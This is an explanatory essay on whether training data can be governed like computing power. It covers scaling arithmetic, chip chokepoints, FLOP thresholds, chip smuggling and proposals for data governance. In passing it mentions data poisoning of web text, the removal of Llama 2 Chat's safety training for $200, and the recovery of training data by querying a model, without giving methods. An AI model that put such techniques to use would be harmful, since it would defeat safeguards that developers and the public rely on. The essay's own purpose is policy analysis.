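# Why training data is harder to control than computing power

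## Data, chips and what makes an input controllable

Developers build a modern AI system by starting with a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and running a program that feeds it examples and adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples better. The examples are the training data, and the arithmetic takes computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips. The most capable models have needed enormous amounts of both. People who work on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that steer how AI is built and used, have therefore asked whether governments could use these needs to restrain a developer who might build something dangerous. Most of their answers concern compute. Data has had less attention, and it is harder to control.

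### The inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, known as the AI triad. Data is what a model learns from, algorithms are the model's design and the method for adjusting its parameters, and compute is the processing power that runs them. Skilled people are needed to supply and combine all three. A better algorithm gets more ability out of the same data and chips, as happened with the transformer, the model design behind most current systems.

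"Data" here means training data, one of seven data components in AI that Sherman (2025) counts in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*. The others include the weights of the finished model and the interfaces through which other software reaches it. Sherman warns that policymakers tend to focus on one component and write lopsided rules. A model's weights are also a file, and a thief who copies them can skip training, but protecting weights is a different problem from controlling the inputs used to produce them.

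### How training uses data

To prepare training data, developers and hired data workers gather raw material, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard form. For a language model, most of this material is web text, which automated programs copy from public sites. Developers add computer code and books, some under licence and some from pirate libraries. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure the size of the corpus in tokens.

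In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it, and the training program corrects the parameters after each batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and continues text well, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

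Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, and it draws on quite different data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images or worked answers written by paid experts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and developers train it to produce more like the ones they prefer. This takes a lot of human labour. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the data-labelling market in 2023, with much of the work going to lower-wage countries.

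Other training data comes from machines. Developers use synthetic text, which is written by a model, partly to save on human labour. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks that software can mark, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Developers call the simulated setting, together with its automatic scoring, a reinforcement-learning environment. The developer has to acquire a stock of tasks and a way of marking them, and the model produces the rest of the data by attempting the tasks.

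Developers have been relying more on the stages that follow pretraining. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that these stages typically need much less compute than pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately compute-intensive. It also finds that gains used to come mostly from larger models and larger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. The amount of data a capable model needs therefore depends on the stage of training and the skill being taught. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens of mostly ordinary text, while a particular skill may depend on a far smaller body of expert work or on enough problems that software can mark.

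### One chip and one file

A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain where a few actors can see, limit or stop what passes through. The supply chain for advanced AI chips has several, because a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Whether an input can have a useful chokepoint depends on more basic properties, which are easiest to see by comparing a single data-centre chip with a single text file that could be used for training.

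Detectability is how easily an outsider can tell that someone holds or uses an input. A single chip is easy to hide, but frontier training takes so many that they are hard to conceal. A server with eight leading chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs permits, a power supply and large buildings. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which programs run in it. A file of training data is much harder to detect because it sits on a drive among other files, and copying it takes no permit and very little electricity.

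Excludability is how reliably someone can be kept from using an input. Whoever has a chip decides whose programs run on it and can unplug it if necessary. A hacker who breaks in loses access once the owner notices. A data file is excludable only while everyone who has it keeps it private. After publication, anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Copyright, contracts and criminal law still apply, but they mainly restrain people who respect them and are hardest to enforce across borders. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

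Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it prevents others from using it. A chip is rival because it can do only so many operations a second, so a second user has to wait for the first. A data file is not rival, since a thousand developers can train on it at once without getting in each other's way. Rivalry and excludability often go together, but they are separate properties: a subscription television channel excludes people who do not pay, yet no viewer uses it up. Rivalry helps regulators keep track of chips. Each chip can be in only one data centre at a time, so someone who knows how many chips the factories sold and where most of them went can estimate how many are unaccounted for, which is not possible with copies of a file.

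Quantifiability is how well an input can be measured in a unit that a rule can use. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Outsiders can also try to estimate the total for the whole market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, put the growth in computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Anyone who holds a data set can count its tokens, so data does not obviously fail this test, but it is less clear whether the count tracks anything worth regulating. The EU's AI Act gives more weight to computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The size of the data set is only one of several criteria that the European Commission can weigh when it designates a model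 itself, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a note from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Sastry and colleagues hold that chips combine these advantages as no other input does.

### The hope, and its two halves

People are drawn to these properties because they hope the makers of a dangerous system will be unable to hide or act freely. Their reasoning is roughly that if such a system can come only from training on vast data with vast compute, its makers must get both from somewhere, and someone will be in a position to notice or refuse to supply them.

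The argument about compute is that a developer needs thousands of chips, and buying, powering or housing them exposes the project to a government that can stop it. The argument about data is that a developer needs trillions of tokens, and collecting, licensing or commissioning them exposes the project in the same way, perhaps to website owners, publishers or the firms that sell expert-written examples. Each argument holds only if the developer cannot do without a large amount of the input and someone else can see or withhold it.

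An input can be necessary for training without being controllable, though people who find data controls plausible often assume that one implies the other. A counterfeiter needs a picture of a banknote as much as the special paper, but a mint that wants to stop forgery guards the paper, since anyone can get the picture from a banknote in circulation. Data hunger, the need of present learning methods for very large amounts of data, could likewise be as real as compute hunger and still leave a government with no way to control the data. Both kinds of hunger are properties of the methods developers use now, and researchers are working to reduce both.

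### The arithmetic that ties data to compute

The amounts of data and compute in a training run are not independent, and a short formula connects them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C = 6ND, C is the total number of operations in the run, in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. For each token, the model does about six operations per parameter. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives its compute as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the formula gives 7.52 × 10^22.

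It leaves open how a developer with a fixed budget should split it between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their methods they fixed the compute, varied the size of the model, and looked for the size with the lowest error. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large ran out of budget before they had seen enough text, so the error traced a valley with the best size at the bottom. Across budgets, the best size and the best number of tokens grew in nearly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter:

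D ≈ 20 × N

The finding overturned earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 work implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' figures imply that both should grow a bit more than threefold. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, a model four times the size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The estimate of how much text a large model should be trained on had risen severalfold within two years, although neither the available text nor the chips had changed.

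Together, the two formulas convert a compute budget into an amount of data. Substituting 20N for D gives C ≈ 120N². A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. For a run of that size, the formula gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, about 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' projection is close, with 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for a model of 1 trillion parameters. Because the amount of data grows with the square root of compute, a hundredfold rise in compute calls for only a tenfold rise in data.

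These textbook figures assume a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) and extrapolate a pattern from models of up to 16 billion parameters to one more than fifty times larger. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also seems to depend on the particular data and training recipe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the original results under three ways of counting parameters and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two other collections of web text, which would cut the 18 trillion tokens to 13 or 14 trillion.

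Current practice departs from the 2022 rule much further, and in the other direction. The rule minimises error for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users would rather overspend on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that training small models for longer is also worthwhile when the deployed model will make many attempts at each question.

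Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 base models whose developers had published both parameter and training token counts. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Many recent models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the compute formula uses only the active parameters, and the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

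At 210 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP would train a dense model of about 0.28 trillion parameters on about 59 trillion tokens, more than three times the text in the textbook case. This is only an illustration, since the median comes from smaller models. The amount of text processed can also be well above the amount a developer has to own, because D counts a token each time the model trains on it. Developers short of good text now commonly train on their best sources several times. Each pass improves the model less than the one before, but in Huang and colleagues' fits for a model of 134 million parameters, four passes over the same text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes over fresh text.

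## The case for controlling chips, and the doubts about it

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through chips on two claims: that compute matters enough to the most capable models for government control of it to be useful, and that such control is possible in practice.

### How the argument runs

The main evidence that compute matters is how much of it developers have bought. The compute behind notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010 and grew 350 million times over in 13 years. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers paying for bigger clusters of chips. They kept paying because the added compute improved their systems. Sastry and colleagues cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which recounts how AI researchers repeatedly tried to build human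 knowledge into their systems and were outdone by simpler methods that used more compute. Research on scaling supports this, since a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute grows. But they also fall as data grows, so the case for controlling chips in particular depends on four other properties of compute.

AI data centres are detectable because they are large. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator looking for them can also ignore nearly all other computing, because AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

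Because AI chips are excludable, a government can restrict who buys them and who rents them. Most users rent time on them from a cloud company. The government can block sales, or it can require cloud companies to turn away certain customers, cap their use or cut them off partway through a project.

Quantifiability covers two measurements. A regulator can measure hardware by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory, and can measure a model by adding up the operations used to train it. Sastry and colleagues treat these separately because a law can apply to models above some total without controlling chips. The two measurements can be checked against each other, since the hardware in a building limits how many operations it could have performed. On the paper's assumptions, an Nvidia H100 (the leading AI chip at the time) has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second and reaches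 about 30% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days would then take about 39,000 of these chips and draw about 50 megawatts before cooling.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the others. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip. New firms cannot enter these markets quickly, so a buyer refused by the existing suppliers has few alternatives.

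Chip production is more concentrated than chip use. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share has been growing. A government that monitored only those companies would miss a lot of chips, and it would have a better chance of finding the rest if it tracked chips from the factories that make them.

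### The ratings

Sastry and colleagues sum up the comparison by rating each input to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on the four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent (secondary input) | Trained AI model (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
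| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is the only column rated high throughout. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and the paper does not justify each one, though most are easy to understand. Data is probably rated medium for excludability because a company can keep a collection private as long as it does not publish or leak it. Its low rating for supply-chain concentration fits the huge number of people and organisations that produce text. However, a single rating has to cover everything from public web pages to a hospital's private scans, which differ greatly in how well their holders can guard them.

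### The copy problem and RSA

The ratings for data and algorithms reflect how easy it is to copy anything that has been published. Sastry and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work by Trask and colleagues, call this the copy problem. Because of it, a control on a file has to work before the first copy gets out. After that, the government would have to reach everyone who has a copy. A chip stays a single object that someone can find and disconnect, so a government can start controlling it at any point in its life.

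In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, the encryption method that the US government later failed to restrict. RSA was especially easy to copy because it is a short piece of mathematics, and anyone who had read a description could write a program that used it.

The comparison between RSA and training data is only partly fair. RSA is an algorithm that a person can memorize, whereas a corpus of 18 trillion tokens takes up about 70 terabytes at a typical four bytes per token, although that still fits on a handful of hard drives. The bigger difference is that RSA's inventors wanted to publish it, while many companies with valuable data have a commercial reason to keep it private. RSA is therefore useful for predicting what happens to data after publication, but of little use for predicting how long a determined owner can keep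 it private.

### The uranium analogy

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to nuclear material, which they cite as an example of successful control. Mills turn uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants process that into fuel for reactors or, at higher grades, for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models. The products of both chains can do good or harm, and both chains involve slow, expensive steps that outsiders can monitor. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency track uranium with export controls, inspections and serial numbers. Sastry and colleagues partly credit this system for the low number of nuclear states and the absence of any nuclear terrorism. Chips may even be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain have only one manufacturer, while the dual-use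 goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, have between 6 and 59 each.

The paper also lists limits to the nuclear analogy. Border guards can detect uranium with instruments because it is radioactive, but they can't detect chips this way. Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable model. The nuclear control system took decades of political struggle and several crises to build, and it still did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

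Their most serious reservation is that controlling chips can affect who trains a powerful model but does little about who uses one after its weights are available to download. Leaked nuclear weapon designs have done limited damage because anyone who has them still needs the material to make a weapon, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product. They can also change it cheaply. Researchers spent $200, using one graphics chip, to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

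The analogy between chips and uranium has another flaw. Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge, since it is where the processing happens. The material being processed is the data. With this correction, the analogy still works fairly well for chips, because inspectors watch centrifuges closely, but it works badly for data. Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that a kilogram of uranium taken from one store has to turn up somewhere else, and copying a file doesn't remove it from the store.

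### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most of the recent doubts concern the training compute thresholds that laws set for models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. Lawmakers chose these thresholds as a rough guide to what a model can do. In a joint 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind say this guide was reasonable when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then took 90 to 99% of training compute and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. They list three reasons why the guide has been getting worse.

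Some computing operations now add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length. This training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test, compared with 50%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimate that using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

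Developers also use compute that the standard sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out. For a model called phi-4, generating synthetic text with a stronger model took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts compute used this way, but the revoked US executive order did not. Neither counts the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, causes a similar gap because regulators usually count only the second model's training.

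The last reason is that users get more out of a finished model by giving it tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. A model of only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a technique that spends more compute on each answer. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Setups like these cost little compared with pretraining, and once somebody works out a good one, others can copy it.

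Better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computation a given capability requires. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models from different years on a single scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP now would require less than 3 × 10^24 in two years.

In December 2026, Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Days before, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27,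 according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan also expects that a company may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, a law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP could miss the models it was meant to cover.

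### What defenders of thresholds reply

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the standard defence, which is that a threshold should work as a first filter. A model above the threshold triggers a notification and then closer study, such as capability tests, and only the test results should decide which precautions the developer has to take. Regulators should adjust the threshold as technology changes and use other measures alongside it. Epoch AI and its co-writers accept much of this. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the same unit works for every company. Measures of capability aren't available before the model exists, and few have the other two advantages.

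This answers the complaint that FLOP totals are imprecise, since a filter can be crude, but only as long as the dangerous models end up above the threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, and Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, but then many more models come under the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even at 10^26, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Such counts rest partly on outside estimates of the kind that Anthropic says have been too high. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and help their richer competitors. Regulators therefore have to keep adjusting the threshold, and each change starts an argument about who should bear the burden.

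In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss rather than computing power. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss would take better algorithms into account. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, and give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal work.

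### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Hardware controls would have problems even if training methods had not changed. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of leading AI chips to China. By early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described attempts to get around the controls by smuggling chips, using chips the rules did not cover, and renting computing power from cloud companies. They also warned that the controls would give China a stronger reason to build a chip industry without American involvement.

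Renting is awkward to regulate because the chips stay where they are allowed to be. A Chinese developer can send its training data over the network to a data centre in another Asian country, run the training there and download the weights. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, treats smuggling and unregulated remote access as back doors that any coherent US policy has to close. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that came under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. One of its executives reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the firm and Nvidia, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), and some of those chips may have ended up in China. According to reports that Rhodium Group relays, the US Commerce Department held off acting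 against Megaspeed for months. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, which restricts what US companies can sell to them.

A week earlier the department had issued a rule meant to close these gaps. Exporters now need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion. Accounts differ on how the rule affects renting. Rhodium Group writes that it closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent US compute in overseas data centres. CyberScoop describes restrictions on data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, but also says data centres everywhere must check whether a customer has owners in those countries.

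To see how much enforcement matters, Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of compute the United States would have to that of all Chinese firms combined, including what they rent abroad, in two scenarios. In the first, the US government takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese customers rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

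| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections could easily be wrong, but they suggest that enforcement would make a large difference within a year or so, and that the difference may not last. By 2030, strict enforcement with fast Chinese production leaves the same fivefold gap as a transactional approach with slow production. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two, partly because US officials fear Chinese retaliation.

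A defender of chip controls can fairly answer that the leaks are limited. A smuggled chip can't be copied, so a Chinese firm that wants 10,000 chips has to physically obtain all 10,000, pay for them and find the electricity to run them. These leaks narrow the gap in computing power without closing it, and the US government can partly reverse them later.

### Which doubts reach the chips themselves

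A government could abandon FLOP thresholds and still control chips. Goemans and colleagues draw a similar distinction, criticising rules that judge a model by its training while classing export controls on chips as a different kind of governance. Reasoning training that uses little compute, uncounted reward models and clever tools all make a FLOP total a poor description of a model, but they do not make a data centre easier to hide or a supplier like ASML easier to replace. Smuggling, renting chips abroad and Chinese chip production do weaken physical control, and would do so even if FLOP totals described models perfectly.

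Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but developers also need less equipment. On the assumptions used above, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,900 H100 chips and 5 megawatts, compared with 39,000 chips and 50 megawatts for 10^26 FLOP. The smaller project would be much easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building, and newer chips would reduce the number needed further.

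People who work on international agreements noticed this as soon as Anthropic published its figures. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called them "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers share algorithmic advances openly, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models does not mean all of them, and that the strongest probably took more compute. If Anthropic's Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26, and matching its successors takes more. Those numbers are guesses, but the reasoning follows a distinction that Sastry and colleagues had already drawn. Any fixed level of capability takes less compute to reach every year,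 while the level at the frontier keeps rising and has so far continued to require enormous resources. Chip controls can therefore influence who gets a capability first, and delay the others, for longer than they can keep it from everyone else. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments use the delay to build defences.

Companies also need chips for much more than the final training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide all their compute between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities. Auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would then limit the share for capabilities. Because the cap would cover all capabilities research, a company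 could not avoid it by keeping each training run small. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress by AI systems that improve AI) by a year.

It is less clear that limits on compute would slow progress in algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Barnett concluded that caps alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, even though the compute needed doubled each year among innovations that used significant resources.

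Confidence in FLOP thresholds is falling, but much of what makes a FLOP total misleading also makes a token count misleading. Longer thinking time or better tools can improve a model without adding any training data. Training with less compute can also mean using less data, which makes the run harder to notice. At the textbook ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses under 6 trillion tokens, compared with about 18 trillion at 10^26. Data is also harder to keep within a border, because a text corpus can be sent over a cable, while a smuggler has to get crates of chips past customs. Renting chips abroad gets around chip controls because the renter can move the data to wherever the chips are.

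Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If a small data set can replace that much compute, governments have good reason to want control of it. But being valuable to a developer does not make the data any easier to detect or withhold.

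## The case for data as a lever of its own

Supporters of data controls concede that files are easier to copy and hide than chips. They still think governments should try to control data, because it determines what a model learns and some of it is much scarcer than web text. Some supporters mainly want to keep dangerous material out of models, while others want to keep valuable material away from rivals.

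### Controlling what a model learns

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) presents data controls as a supplement to chip controls and to tests of finished models. Chip controls limit how much training a developer can do, but not what the model learns. Tests come only after the developer has built the model. Rules on data could keep dangerous material out of the training set before training begins. A regulator could also apply them at several points, since data passes from its producers through web scrapers and commercial vendors to the developer.

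Hausenloy and colleagues also hope that control of data could slow AI development as a whole. Good public text is finite, so a government that controlled access to it could keep models from growing faster than society can adapt. But they mistakenly write that data requirements rise roughly in line with compute, when the work they cite, by Hoffmann and colleagues, implies that these requirements grow only with the square root of compute. A shortage of data would therefore hold developers back less than Hausenloy and colleagues suggest.

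Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge five obstacles to controlling data and propose a mechanism for each. Data is non-rival, often non-excludable, easy to copy, easy to move in secret and open to tampering. An attacker can tamper with it by planting harmful text on web pages that scrapers will collect, a technique called data poisoning.

| Weakness of data | Proposed mechanism | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
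| Anyone can copy it cheaply | Canary tokens | Data producers, the regulator, developers |
| Attackers can tamper with it | Mandatory filtering | Developers |
| It is hard to keep people from using it | Mandatory reporting | Developers and vendors |
| Many people can use it at once | Security for data sets | Developers and vendors |
| People can move it in secret | Know-your-customer rules | Vendors |

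A canary token is a random string that someone puts in a document to recognise it later. The producer of a web page with dangerous technical details would add a token and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers which tokens to look for, and developers would have to scan their training data and remove any document that contained one. The scan would catch copies of the page too, since a copy normally includes the token. But a developer who wanted the page could delete the token. The list of registered tokens would also be a risk, because anyone who obtained it could use it to search for the most dangerous pages.

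Under mandatory filtering, a government safety agency would set criteria for harmful content, developers would run automated classifiers over their data to remove it, and auditors would check the results. Developers already filter for quality, as Meta did with Llama 3, so the tools exist. But using a large language model to read a whole corpus is expensive. Agreeing on the criteria may be harder. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may need to be trained on racist text to recognise racism.

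Reporting rules would require developers and vendors to disclose their data sets to a government auditor, including their sources, size, composition and how they were filtered. The rules would not stop developers from taking data, but developers would have to account for where it came from. To spare small companies, the rules would at first apply only above some level of spending on training, so even this data rule would depend on a measure other than data.

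Under the security proposal, companies would guard training data as they guard model weights, with encryption, access controls and regular audits. A thief could use the pretraining data to build a similar model, or the post-training data to improve a rival's model. Thieves can also recover training data by questioning the finished model, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is no widely recognised defence against this.

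Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where they help prevent money laundering. If they applied to data, a vendor selling a large amount of it, or certain kinds, would have to verify the buyer's identity and keep a record for the government.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce these measures in three phases. The first would use canary tokens to find out how much unauthorised use there is. The second would add reporting and customer checks, and the third would add filtering and security if they prove necessary. This order keeps early costs down but handles the copy problem badly. Security does the most good before a data set leaks, and some of the most valuable sets might have leaked by the third phase.

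Most of the mechanisms also depend on the developer's cooperation. Someone training a dangerous model in secret can ignore the tokens, skip the filtering and file no report. But security and customer checks work through whoever holds the data, so they can stop an uncooperative developer who has no other source. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that in the long run, developers could generate synthetic data covertly or find methods that need much less data.

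### Small models with the right data

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that a small model with the right data can be as good as a large one at a particular task. They therefore criticize laws that use parameter or FLOP thresholds to pick out models, based on the assumption that the large ones are the risky ones.

The main example Gupta and colleagues give is image segmentation, in which a model divides a picture into regions that each show one kind of object. It can be used to assess damaged buildings and also to choose military targets. They compared the published scores of two models on RefCOCO, a common benchmark. Google's PaliGemma has 3 billion parameters. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, has 170 million, about an eighteenth as many. The score measures how closely the region a model marks overlaps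 with the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. UniLSeg scored 81.7 and PaliGemma 73.4, a gap of 8.3 points, although a caption in the paper gives it as 9.4.

This comparison is good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to skill at a single task, but weak evidence about the effect of data. Gupta and colleagues did not train any models for it, and the specialist and generalist models they chose differ in design and purpose as well as in data. To isolate the effect of data, they would have had to train the same model on different data sets.

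Some of their other evidence has even less to do with data. In under a year, researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, from 81.8% to 84.4%, while cutting the number of operations needed to process one image by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. The improvement came from better model designs, and the operation counts don't include training. A more relevant result comes from question answering, where researchers used Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning to train a model to answer from documents that it looks up. Afterwards, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3.5, which is normally much better.

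Gupta and colleagues suggest that such results arise because a model learns the form of its output, such as grammar, early in training, and a bigger model learns this better. Once the model is fluent, better data helps it more than extra size does. If they are right, a regulator who looks only at size will miss many capable specialized models.

Gupta and colleagues propose starting with laws that already cover certain kinds of data, such as classified documents, personal information and child sexual abuse material. A model is extremely unlikely to reveal a particular person's social security number if the number was never in its data. However, they also describe "derivation", in which a model combines harmless pieces of information into something new. Their example is a system that reads introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket. Derivation is harder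 to prevent by restricting data, because a government can hardly ban textbooks.

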